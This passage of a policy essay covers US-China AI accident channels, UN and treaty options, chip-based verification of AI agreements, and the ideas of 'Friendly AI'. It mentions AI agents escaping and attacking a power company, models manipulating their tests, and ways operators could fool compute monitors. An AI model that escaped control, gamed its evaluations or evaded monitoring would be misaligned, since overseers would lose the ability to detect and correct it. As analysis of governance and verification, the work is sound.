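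A government may have an even stronger reason to keep quiet about an AI accident, because the rival can learn from a report how capable a model is and how badly its developer controls it. The rival might then use the report to justify new restrictions, and if every warning leads to a ban, both sides will stop sending warnings. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, says other security claims are already being used this way. The United States has restricted Chinese robots and power equipment on cybersecurity grounds. A Chinese government database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the Chinese company Alibaba then banned its staff from using it. The centre worries that such moves could undermine the dialogue.

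In the favourable view, a channel has a modest purpose. Sun, who works at the same centre, told Lim and Kok that a warning system only requires the two countries to recognise that both are vulnerable, not to trust each other first. Suppose agents from an American company start attacking a Chinese power company. Chinese officials may not know whether it is an accident or an attack by the American government, and they might strike back. A quick message from Washington saying that the agents had escaped might prevent that. If it included details that Chinese engineers could check, Beijing could find it useful without trusting Washington in general.

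George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, considers the September talks a success but expects substantive results only after the two sides build trust. The German Marshall Fund had low expectations for the summit but argued that talks could prepare the way for serious coordination once the dangers become harder to ignore.

The Chinese commentary suggests how warnings might lead to further cooperation. It argues that without reports, nobody builds up the record of cases needed to see how the risks are changing. Two governments that had classified a dozen escapes together would have a shared vocabulary and some evidence about which safeguards failed. They could then compare tests for those failures, and later require them. Each step would be more burdensome than the one before, because reporting an accident takes little time and causes some embarrassment, while a required test delays every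 new model.

A warning channel would do little about the hidden progress that Fudenberg and Koh identify as a threat to pacing, because it is meant for reporting accidents. A laboratory that secretly raced ahead without an accident would never have to report anything. For now, the US-China arrangements consist mostly of talks, along with a promised warning channel and one unwritten limit on military use, and none of them makes it less profitable to build AI quickly.

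### The United Nations

The UN's main bodies on AI include far more countries than the US-China talks do, but they have less to do with the race. The General Assembly created them without a vote in August 2025, in resolution 79/325.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals rather than as government representatives. No more than two can come from the same country. They summarize existing research in a yearly report, which the resolution says must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel can therefore explain how likely a danger is but can't tell governments what to do about it. It has no power to inspect laboratories or demand data from companies, so it may know less than the companies do about their newest models.

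The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments, companies, researchers and others discuss such findings. The resolution set the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The co-chairs summarize the discussion, but nobody has to act on the summary. Both bodies cover only non-military AI, which leaves out the uses that rival armies care about most.

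In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. China voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach by the UN. Two Americans still joined it, since the members don't represent their governments.

On the five-grade scale, the dialogue counts as talking, as does most of the panel's work. But the panel could make higher grades easier to reach. If American and Chinese scientists sign the same description of a danger, their governments will find it harder to blame disagreement on the science. The panel also gives developing countries a say, which matters to some of the Chinese experts quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina. One of them warns against letting a few technological powers govern AI as a closed club.

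UN negotiations on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, could go further. On 21 November 2026, two days after the Shenzhen meeting, governments at an arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules, after 13 years of discussion. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text but that governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

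For now, the decision binds governments only to negotiate. The conference works by consensus, so the United States, Russia or China can block a text, and the countries with the most to give up can shape the result. The outcome will also depend on definitions. In 2022 China proposed to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons but defined them partly as weapons that nobody can stop once they have started, so an army could avoid the ban by adding an off switch. A strict, binding text would set a common limit on one military use of AI, but countries would still need a way to check compliance, and they could go on competing over everything else.

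### Britain's compact and its missing bill

Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China, to seek a Manchester Compact on AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed it on 30 November 2026 in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), and warned that AI could soon start to improve itself without human direction. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

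On paper, the compact is more ambitious than anything the United States and China have agreed to. Disclosure would serve as a form of warning, independent checks could involve shared tests, and human oversight would be a common limit. But the compact is only a proposal, and G20 agreements aren't legally binding. Stan notes that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. A version that Washington accepted would probably let each government decide what counts as adequate oversight, which would do little to change the incentive to go faster.

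The compact has already affected British policy. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September, but according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026), Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first. If the G20 approved the compact late in 2027 and a bill then took a year to pass, British law would place no new duties on AI developers before the end of 2028. If the G20 failed to agree, the wait could be longer.

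The EU, China and several American states all regulated AI without waiting for the rest of the world. Britain has some reasons to wait, because companies dislike switching from one set of rules to another, and a country with a smaller market than the EU has less power to make foreign developers comply. A British law might also need rewriting if it differed from a later international standard, but Parliament can amend it.

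Waiting could also weaken the compact. Britain has a government institute that tests advanced models, but it relies largely on companies' cooperation. A short law requiring developers to report serious accidents would be useful whatever the G20 decides, because a government can't warn others about accidents it doesn't know about.

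## What a stronger United Nations could and could not change

The UN's current AI bodies can only study and discuss the technology. A stronger UN might stop countries from gaining an advantage by cutting corners on safety, but that would depend on which powers it had and whether they were effective against the two countries that lead in AI.

### What limits the UN now

Treaties bind only the countries that join them, and the General Assembly's resolutions on AI are recommendations. Getting every important country to consent can take decades. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and still isn't in force, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

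The Security Council can impose duties on countries without their consent. In 2004 it ordered every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. In principle it could issue a similar order about dangerous AI. But a decision needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. After the UN's main court ruled in 1986 that the United States had broken international law in Nicaragua, the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply.

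The UN also has no inspectors for AI. Nuclear treaties rely on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors count nuclear material and check that countries don't divert it to weapons. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools the agency uses. A public database of news, research papers and chip shipments would be easy to build, because it needs nobody's permission. But Krawec rates a compulsory list of the hardware in each data centre as hardly feasible today, because no central body exists to demand one.

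Even the IAEA can't punish violators itself. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) notes that it only refers violations to the Security Council, which may then act.

### When cheating pays

A state does better by breaking a safety rule if

gain from speed > (chance of detection × penalty) + its own share of the added risk.

The last term is the harm the state expects to suffer if its haste causes a disaster. It faces this risk whether or not it gets caught.

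In an example with invented numbers, a country gains 10 by skipping safety work, faces a penalty of 20 if caught, and takes on a safety risk with an expected loss of 2. If the chance of detection is 30%, its total expected loss is 6 + 2 = 8, which is less than the gain. At 50%, the expected loss rises to 10 + 2 = 12, and the country does better by doing the safety work. The break-even chance of detection is 40%.

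The chance of "detection" has to mean the chance that a violation is punished, which requires other countries to notice it, agree on what they saw and be willing to act. If inspectors catch 80% of violations but governments punish only half of those, the chance of punishment is 40%, and the country in the example can expect to lose nothing by cheating.

### Four reforms, added one at a time

Suppose the UN gains new powers in four steps, while the country's gain from speed stays at 10 and its own risk at 2. All the numbers here are invented. The chance of detection starts at 10%, through spies and journalists, and rises to 50% with inspectors. A country that breaks a binding rule loses 5 in goodwill and business, even without formal penalties.

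| Reform | Chance of detection | Penalty | Average cost of cheating, with own risk | Does cutting corners still pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| No veto | 10% | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Binding rules by majority vote | 10% | 5 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Funded inspectors | 50% | 5 | 4.5 | Yes |
| Formal penalties | 50% | 20 | 12 | No |

Abolishing the veto would stop a great power from blocking action against itself, but on its own it would change nothing in the table, because there is still no AI rule to enforce. It would also be very hard to achieve, since all five permanent members must ratify any amendment to the UN Charter and any one of them could block it.

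Majority voting would create a rule and give countries a small reason not to break it. It would also let countries with no advanced AI outvote the two that have the most, the United States and China. Those two might then leave the system or ignore it, and a rule that neither follows would not affect their race.

Inspectors would raise the chance of detecting violations, but they would need funding. The United States and China are together responsible for paying more than 40% of the UN's regular budget, and either could leave an inspectorate short of money by paying late. An AI agency would need funding that the countries under inspection couldn't withhold.

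Adding penalties makes cheating a bad bet, but only because inspectors are already in place. With the original 10% chance of detection, a penalty of 20 would raise the average loss from cheating to only 4. The UN would also depend on its members to enforce the penalty. Countries that stopped trading with the United States or China would hurt themselves badly, so a government might reasonably doubt that they would follow through.

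None of the four reforms changes a country's own share of the risk. A government that believed its haste endangered its own people by more than 10 would have reason to be careful even without a UN. The scientific panel could therefore matter despite its lack of power, if it convinced leaders that the danger was real and would reach them.

The calculation changes for a state that expects a decisive lead, one so large that rivals could never catch up. If the gain rises from 10 to 30, the break-even chance of detection is 140%, so even certain detection would not deter the state. The state may also discount the penalty. A country that expected to dominate the world economy within two years wouldn't worry much about sanctions that took three years to organise, and might expect to be strong enough by then to make others lift them. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) adds that such a state has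 little reason to accept monitoring, because it would warn rivals and weaken the state's advantage.

### Three treaties

The economist Scott Barrett argues that treaties have to be self-enforcing, because no world government can make countries keep them. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), he explains that a treaty lasts only if its members do better by staying and complying than by leaving or cheating, given how the other members would respond. The threat of punishment also has to be credible, so the countries carrying it out must not lose too much by doing so.

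The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned a whole class of weapons but failed to stop the Soviet Union from developing them. The treaty provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union joined at the start and secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Any member could complain to the Security Council about a violation, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Russia admitted the programme only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

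Without inspections, a country that keeps a treaty also has trouble convincing others that it does. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, but Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues hadn't believed it. Governments negotiated a system of inspections from 1995 to 2001, but the United States rejected the draft, partly because it thought inspectors might learn commercial and military secrets.

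The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every UN member has now joined, is Barrett's best example of a treaty that works. Members could not trade CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, with countries outside the treaty. Later they also stopped importing refrigerators and other products that contained CFCs from those countries. Once most large economies had joined, staying out meant losing customers and supplies. The treaty took effect only after countries that used two-thirds of the world's CFCs had ratified it, so no country risked making sacrifices almost alone. A fund helped poorer members with the cost.

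Monitoring also helped. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Measurements from South Korea and Japan showed that much of the increase came from eastern China, and emissions soon fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down. But cheating offered little gain, since manufacturers had affordable substitutes and no government expected CFCs to give it a strategic advantage over its rivals.

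The stakes of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, are closer to those of AI. Its members, apart from five recognised nuclear powers, promise not to build nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections. The inspections worked in North Korea, where samples in 1992 indicated that the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea expelled inspectors in December 2002, announced its exit from the treaty a month later, and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed major sanctions only after the test, more than three and a half years after the exit. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

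Given how short the American lead in AI is, a penalty that took that long would be almost useless. An AI treaty would need to deal with withdrawal as well as secret cheating, since a country could stockpile chips as a member and then leave.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has done better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Controls on nuclear exports and American promises to defend allies also helped. But the treaty mostly restrains countries that don't have the weapons. The five countries it lets keep them are the five with vetoes in the Security Council, and it did not stop the superpowers from building tens of thousands more. A similar AI treaty could keep smaller countries out of the race while the United States and China continued it.

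Barrett's theory gives some reason to think two rivals can manage what 190 countries can't. Suppose a precaution costs each country that takes it 5 and benefits every country, itself included, by 2. If three countries take it, each gets 6 at a cost of 5. If one drops out, the other two would get only 4 each, so they would stop too, and the country that left would lose its net gain of 1. But if four countries take the precaution, one can leave and still get 6 from the other three without bearing the cost. The agreement therefore settles at three members, whether the world has ten countries or 190.

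A larger benefit can make a two-country deal stable. If each precaution is worth 3 to both countries, each gains 6 and gives up 5 as long as both take part, and neither can leave without ending the arrangement. This works only if each country quickly sees when the other has stopped.

### Certification backed by trade

Trager and colleagues apply the Montreal approach to AI by proposing an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than companies. To qualify, a country would have to adopt international safety standards and show it could enforce them. Certified countries would refuse products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips.

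The standards might require licences for models trained with more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Companies that train large models would also need licences, as would data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The organisation would inspect companies on behalf of small countries that couldn't afford their own regulator.

To get a certificate, a country would have to write the trade limits into its own law. Countries usually hesitate to punish a violator because each would rather leave the burden to others. Under this plan the punishment would be automatic, so it would need no vote in the Security Council, and countries would have to act together to stop it. Trager and colleagues aren't sure that the organisation should belong to the UN, because the permanent members' interests differ more over AI than over nuclear power. They would be willing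 to start with a small group of countries.

Cutting off access to customers and chips could work well against a small country that wanted to attract AI companies with weak rules, since the country would lose far more than it could earn. It would work much less well against the United States, whose chips and models other countries would have to give up, or against China, which has an enormous home market and makes many of its own chips. Trager and colleagues concede that if one of a few key markets left the arrangement, others might follow.

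The import ban would also be hard to apply. In 1993 the members of the Montreal Protocol gave up on banning products made with CFCs but no longer containing any, because a ban wasn't practical. AI leaves even fewer traces in a finished product, so a customs officer can't tell whether an uncertified model wrote part of a washing machine's software.

The proposal's main limit is that it covers only civilian AI. In a shorter account, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack say they leave out military and intelligence systems because those probably need a separate approach. A government could therefore build a dangerous model in its defence ministry and keep its certificate, much as national security exemptions allow under other AI laws. Trager and colleagues defend the limit by arguing that companies do most advanced AI work and that arms control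 would take longer to negotiate. They hope civilian inspections would test methods that armies might later accept.

### A convention on AGI and a pact without trust

In *Zero-Sum Power Politics vs. Synergetic Politics for Human Security*, Jerome Glenn (2023) of the Millennium Project suggests that the United States and China jointly ask the General Assembly to create a UN Convention on AGI. He doubts that a copy of the IAEA would be enough, because it would probably be too static for a technology that keeps changing.

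In another paper, *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, Glenn imagines a UN agency that audits AGI systems continuously, since they can rewrite their own code. The treaty would authorise Interpol to freeze any system that failed an audit or had no licence. The agency would also use its own AGI, because only an AGI could keep up with the others.

A convention would supply the binding rule that the UN lacks, but it is doubtful that the freezing power could be enforced. Interpol helps national police forces cooperate but has no force of its own that could enter a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia against the government's wishes. The convention could also come too late. Glenn thinks the treaty and its institutions might take ten or twenty years or more to set up, while some experts he cites expected AGI before 2030.

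The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, proposes a coalition led by the two rivals, the United States and China (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The coalition would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, while leaving people free to use today's safe AI. Verification is central to the plan because the members would not trust one another.

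Shlomit Wagman, a former Israeli regulator who worked on international rules against money laundering, also thinks a deal can work without trust. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs rather than a permanent speed limit. The signs could include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, or models trying harder to manipulate their tests. When the signs appeared, both countries would slow or pause specified work before the dangerous capability arrived. She says perfect verification is impossible, so the aim should be to make cheating detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that complying is the rational choice.

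Wagman's goal is the compliance condition stated in words. Her plan requires little of either country at first, which makes it easier to sign. But the restrictions would take effect just when a lead was most valuable, so a penalty that deterred cheating when the two countries signed might by then be too small.

### How inspectors could count chips

AI methods and data are easy to hide, but chips are physical objects. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, therefore put chips at the centre of verification. A system could work roughly like this:

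1. Countries declare their advanced chips and where they are. Inspectors compare the lists with sales records from the few companies that make such chips.
2. Intelligence agencies look for undeclared data centres, which need large amounts of power and give off heat that satellites can detect.
3. Instruments in the declared data centres check what kind of work the chips are doing.
4. Inspectors re-run a small random sample of the work to see whether they get the same results.

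The electric current supplied to an AI chip can show whether the chip is training a model. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) put a sensor around a chip's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference (running a finished model). A program learned to recognize idling and inference and flagged everything else. It caught at least 99.9% of the short stretches of forbidden training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. When training alternated with permitted work, the program detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

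The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for patterns instead of investigating each one. If the operator secretly trained a model while the program was learning what permitted work looked like, the program could also miss later training without giving any sign of a problem.

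It is harder to check exactly what work a chip did without revealing secrets. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a possible solution, in which a country's chips record digital fingerprints of their data as they run. A fingerprint reveals nothing about the data, but it no longer matches if somebody changes the data. Later, the country brings the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides guard. There, a program that both sides have read confirms that the data match the fingerprints, checks whether the work followed the rules, and reports only the result. The inspecting side can also keep its test questions secret, so nobody can train a model just to pass them.

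Anthropic is working on cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer (*Progress on provable inference for large language models*, 2026). If a treaty allowed companies to use only approved models for AI research, such proofs could help show that they weren't using a newer one.

### What the count would miss

Counting chips at declared data centres can't reveal an undeclared one. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was checking its declared sites. An AI treaty would have the same weakness and would need spies, satellites and whistleblowers to find undeclared sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends six layers of checks for this reason, and considers how to protect whistleblowers from their own governments. Three independent methods that each have a 25% chance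 of catching a violation have a 58% chance together, which would be enough to make the country in the invented example comply instead of cheat.

Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres, so inspectors would have to watch those too. Better algorithms would make counting chips even less useful, and if Goertzel is right about scattered ordinary computers, inspectors could not find every project that way.

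Inference can hide dangerous work as well. A company could run thousands of copies of an existing model as AI researchers, and on a power meter this might look the same as the permitted inference that serves customers. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the purpose of all their computing and publish how much goes to making AI more capable. They argue that a company could cheat if it only had to keep basic logs, but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing, a company that reported spending 20% on capability research might really be spending 26%.

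AI in weapons is harder still to verify. Harack and colleagues think even five years of serious work would allow only limited verification, because armies won't let a rival examine a drone's software. A treaty that limited training in data centres could slow the development of new models, but it couldn't show how a missile chose its target.

Every extra check may also give away secrets. Daley compares this to the nuclear test talks of 1963, when Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. The two governments and Britain eventually banned tests everywhere except underground. Daley warns that better AI could worsen this problem. Software that extracts more evidence of cheating from a power record can also reveal more about how a rival trains its models, which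 gives the rival more reason to refuse the sensor.

### How ready the methods are in 2026

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that governments couldn't yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could within a few years if they made a serious effort. IFP, an American think tank, says in a 2026 report that none of the main verification technologies is mature and that, even by optimistic estimates, barely 50 people worldwide work on them.

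Some teams have moved from theory to prototypes. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed* describes a pilot that re-runs computations from a rack of Nvidia chips. Amodo, a British hardware company, builds such systems and so has an interest in their success. Another company, Lucid Computing, is letting a government-funded team try to defeat its equipment and publish the results, including the failures. Such tests matter because a great power would attack the equipment much harder than an ordinary company would. Harack warns that the security features in today's commercial chips are good enough to protect business secrets but may not withstand attacks by the United States or China.

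American and Chinese researchers are also working on the problem together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) compare verification through human oversight, mathematical proofs and physical infrastructure. They say the methods vary in maturity and need further testing.

If governments signed a deal today, they would have to use cruder methods to verify it. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology. IFP expects that a reliable international deal would now require large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres. In that case, a treaty meant to slow AI would also stop much of its ordinary use. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, is more hopeful in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*,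 arguing that better tools would let the data centres restart.

### How cooperation could remove the incentive

The reforms in the thought experiment left the gain from speed at 10, but cooperation could reduce it. Much of that gain is protection against a rival that may also be cutting corners. Suppose this protection accounts for 6 of the 10. If inspections show that the rival is being careful, the gain falls to 4 and the break-even chance of detection falls from 40% to 10%. Even imperfect inspections could detect corner-cutting that often. This argument applies to a government that mainly wants security, but one that wants to dominate may see a careful rival as an opportunity.

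The deal would also need few members at first. Two countries can watch each other more closely than 190 can, and each can punish cheating by speeding up again. A country can carry out that threat much faster than the UN can impose sanctions, and with relatively little harm to itself, as Barrett's theory requires. The threat fails if cheating stays hidden for too long, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

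Cutting off chips and chipmaking machines would be another quick penalty. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading chips that American companies design. If the Netherlands and Taiwan joined the agreement, they could stop deliveries to a violator within weeks. This would be a serious threat even to the United States, but the Netherlands and Taiwan depend on American protection and might not dare to act. China would lose less because it already does without ASML's best machines.

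For all this to work, several things have to be true at once:

- Both governments accept checks on military data centres and on models that companies use only internally.
- The instruments withstand attempts by a great power to fool them, and intelligence agencies are confident that they would find a large secret data centre.
- Detection and punishment take weeks, and the two sides have agreed beforehand on what counts as a violation.
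- Neither side thinks it is about to win a decisive lead.
- Leaders in both countries believe that an AI disaster would hurt their own people.

A stronger UN could run a neutral data centre, employ inspectors from countries outside the rivalry and give smaller states a say in the standards. It couldn't make the two leading powers willing to be inspected, even by taking away their vetoes.

The UN's existing powers would become much more useful once Washington and Beijing had a deal. Trager and colleagues point out that the permanent members share an interest in keeping smaller actors from threatening them with AI. They had a similar interest in 2004, when the Security Council voted unanimously to require every country to act against the spread of weapons to terrorists. If all five permanent members agreed on limits for AI, the Council could impose them on the rest of the world without any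 reform.

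## What friendliness means, and to whom

An agreement between the great powers could make AI development slower and more careful without settling whom the finished systems should benefit. The people who first called AI "friendly" meant that it should benefit humans in general.

### Friendly AI

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) applied the term "Friendly AI" to systems that can make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit humans and don't harm them. A system can meet this definition without feeling anything like human friendship. His quick summary of the aim included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". A short article from the same year, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), describes actions that are, on the whole, good for "humans and humanity". Neither definition mentions the nationality of the humans or who owns the system.

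Yudkowsky also considered what should happen when a system's job changes. Someone picturing an AI that runs a city's traffic lights will disagree about what friendly behaviour looks like with someone picturing one that manages an entire solar system. Yudkowsky held that a perfectly friendly AI would do whatever was friendly in the job it had. As a traffic controller it would minimise accidents, and if people later put it in charge of the solar system, it would take everything else that matters into account. It would also act rightly even if all its programmers were wrong about what was right. He meant this as an ideal to measure designs against and didn't claim to know how to build it.

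### Coherent extrapolated volition

Somebody still has to decide what counts as a benefit. Yudkowsky didn't want programmers to write their own moral principles into an AI, because those principles might be wrong and because programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that the first superintelligent AI should instead work out what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we would like to be, and had grown up together for longer.

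Yudkowsky explains the idea with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so although Fred decides on box A, his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and tells himself he is protecting other people. In fact he hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and this belief would grow stronger as he matured. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the murder.

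The AI would extrapolate everyone's wishes and act where they agreed. A strong, settled wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference held by 60%, and preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. The essay later treats these weights as provisional. The procedure was only a starting point, which humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace.

Yudkowsky included everyone partly to avoid giving people a motive to fight over whose values the first such AI would have. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are clever and cautious enough to fear that their own mistakes could ruin the future of Islam. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew writing the same program. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless. They would have to give him advice that could correct even someone deeply wrong, such as to rely on what he would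 want if he knew more, and to include the whole world in the calculation. By the same reasoning, they should follow that advice themselves.

The argument carries over to rival governments. Neither Washington nor Beijing would accept a superintelligence with the other's values, but each might prefer a neutral procedure to losing. But Yudkowsky leaves out people who simply want to rule the world, and a government that expects to win the race has little reason to be neutral. Each side would also have to check that the other had built the neutral version, which would be much harder than counting chips.

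### Joy, growth, freedom and blended values

Ben Goertzel summed up friendliness in 2006 as "Joy, Growth and Freedom". A friendly AI would promote joy and growth, for individuals and for humanity as a whole, and respect people's right to make their own choices.

Goertzel and Pitt doubt that humanity's wishes would converge, however much people learned. They also think programmers would have to make many subtle judgments to turn extrapolated volition into software. They propose coherent blended volition, in which people work out their shared values themselves. A blend combines the most important parts of different views into a new whole, and everyone involved has to agree that it keeps enough of their own view. If half a country wants strict religious law and the other half wants none, averaging their views would produce a half-strict law that neither half wants. A blend might instead let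 each community make its own rules, as long as anyone could leave.

Goertzel and Pitt take as their model a method that helped South Africans end apartheid peacefully. Opponents explored possible futures together in detail, and Goertzel and Pitt hoped that internet tools could help people do the same worldwide. That would be slow, and a race leaves little time. Cox (2015), in *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation*, also favours negotiation, but warns that the parties may agree on something that abuses outsiders. He suggests treating others as they would want to be treated, rather than as we would want to be treated in their place.

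By any of these definitions, a system that cares only about one country's citizens is not friendly, no matter how well it treats them.

### Obedience, loyalty and obeying the law

Suppose a prison officer beats a prisoner and tells the prison's AI system to delete the video.

| Disposition | What the system aims at | What it does with the video |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | Carrying out instructions | Deletes it |
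| Loyalty | Its owner's interests | Deletes it, unless a cover-up would hurt the prison service more |
| Compliance with the law | Following the rules in force | Keeps it if the law requires that |
| Friendliness | People's benefit, including the prisoner's | Keeps it, and calls a doctor |

The four dispositions usually lead to the same behaviour, so an inspector could watch the system for months without knowing which one it had. Cox similarly distinguishes an AI that is friendly to humans out of "mere partisanship" from one that intends to promote the good. The difference shows only when the interests of the AI's friends conflict with somebody else's.

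Yudkowsky was especially wary of obedience. He described a genie that warns Fred his wish is dangerous but grants it anyway when Fred tells it to stop arguing. He didn't think this counted as helping Fred, and he saw little moral difference between killing a man that way and shooting him.

### Three ways friendliness can be narrow

A system's friendliness can be narrow in three ways:

- **Few people count.** The system gives no weight to what happens to anyone outside a certain group.
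- **Few values count.** The system protects people's safety, for example, but not their freedom. Yudkowsky's example is *With Folded Hands*, a science fiction story in which robots keep humans from all harm and leave them no liberty. He argues that people have hundreds of drives, so an AI that copied only ten of them would trample on the rest.
- **The system learned from few kinds of situation.** It would care about a stranger's suffering but doesn't recognise it in an unfamiliar setting.

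In 2008, Goertzel and Stephan Bugaj presented a theory of moral development in AI that touches on two of these, and Goertzel and Pitt build on it. At the middle stage, empathy is most reliable toward people like oneself and in situations like those one has been through. At the mature stage, reason extends it to unfamiliar people and situations.

Imagine an AI system that guards a border. For years it protects citizens faithfully, treats foreigners as threats, and stops several real attacks. Then an earthquake strikes, and the government puts the system in charge of relief on its side of the border. Thousands of hungry foreigners arrive at the crossing, and the system keeps them out.

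Any of the three kinds of narrowness could explain this. The system may know that the foreigners are harmless and hungry but give that no weight. It may value only safety, and judge that a crowded camp is a risk to everyone. Or it may care about foreigners, but have seen crowds at the border only when they were attacking, so it mistakes this one for an attack.

The government could find out more by giving the system reliable proof that the crowd is unarmed and that there is enough food and space for all. A system that had merely misread the crowd would let them in and help them. One that valued only safety would also feed them, but might refuse to let anyone leave the camp to look for relatives. A system that gave no weight to foreigners' welfare would not change its decision.

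The remedies differ too. More varied training could teach a system that not every crowd is an attack. It would do much less for a system that recognises foreigners' suffering but ignores it, because that system needs a different goal.

### When narrowness becomes distortion

Many narrow jobs are harmless. An ambulance crew can serve one region, and a lawyer one client, without believing that other people are worthless. Similarly, a missile-defence system can protect a single city without having a distorted idea of friendliness.

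Narrowness becomes distortion when a system has a false picture of the people it leaves out, or harms them in ways its job doesn't require. The border system would be doing its job if it stopped an armed group, but it would be distorted if it classed a lost child as a threat. It would also be distorted if it kept treating foreigners as threats after its job changed to helping people. Distortion can also affect citizens. If the system learned to recognise them by how they usually behave, it might treat a protester as a foreigner.

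### The case for an obedient tool

A government might answer that it never wanted a friendly AI, only one to guard its border, and that it should have used a different system for earthquake relief. On this view, a limited tool that follows orders is safer than a system that acts on its own idea of the good. That idea could be wrong, and the more powerful the system, the harder it would be for people to correct the mistake. Cox adds that an AI could act against human interests because it was ethical, since people often treat one another and the environment badly.

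Yudkowsky accepted part of this argument. If his AI couldn't work out what humanity wanted, it would call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing. He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", a person who could look at the predicted outcome and stop the AI before it acted.

However, the case for a tool depends on keeping the tool limited, and competition gives governments a reason to expand the tool's duties. An obedient system with wide duties is only as friendly as its owner. Goertzel and Pitt mention an argument that moderately advanced AI in the hands of someone with immoral aims may be more dangerous than highly advanced AI that goes wrong by itself. Soldiers and clerks sometimes refuse cruel orders, which limits what a government can do, and replacing them with obedient machines would remove that limit.

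A system could also refuse seriously harmful orders but never resist correction or shutdown. A determined government could overcome those refusals by retraining it, but the system would not seize control. This answers much of the worry about AI acting on its own view of the good, though someone would still have to decide which orders were harmful enough to refuse.

### Asking for narrow values and acquiring them by accident

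Armies, police forces and ruling parties could end up with narrowly friendly AI in two ways. They might ask for a system that puts them first. War-game studies, tests of political content and research on secret loyalties mostly concern what such users ask for and get. Or training on a narrow task might change a model's general character without anyone asking for it. This would be harder to prevent, because a buyer could specify a fair-minded system and still not receive one.

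Goertzel's view that AI systems learn their values largely from what they do is a claim of the second kind. It doesn't fit today's language models very well, because ordinary use leaves their weights unchanged. An army that used an unmodified model to choose targets would not make the model crueller. The worry does apply to fine-tuning, where developers train a finished model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples.

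### Emergent misalignment

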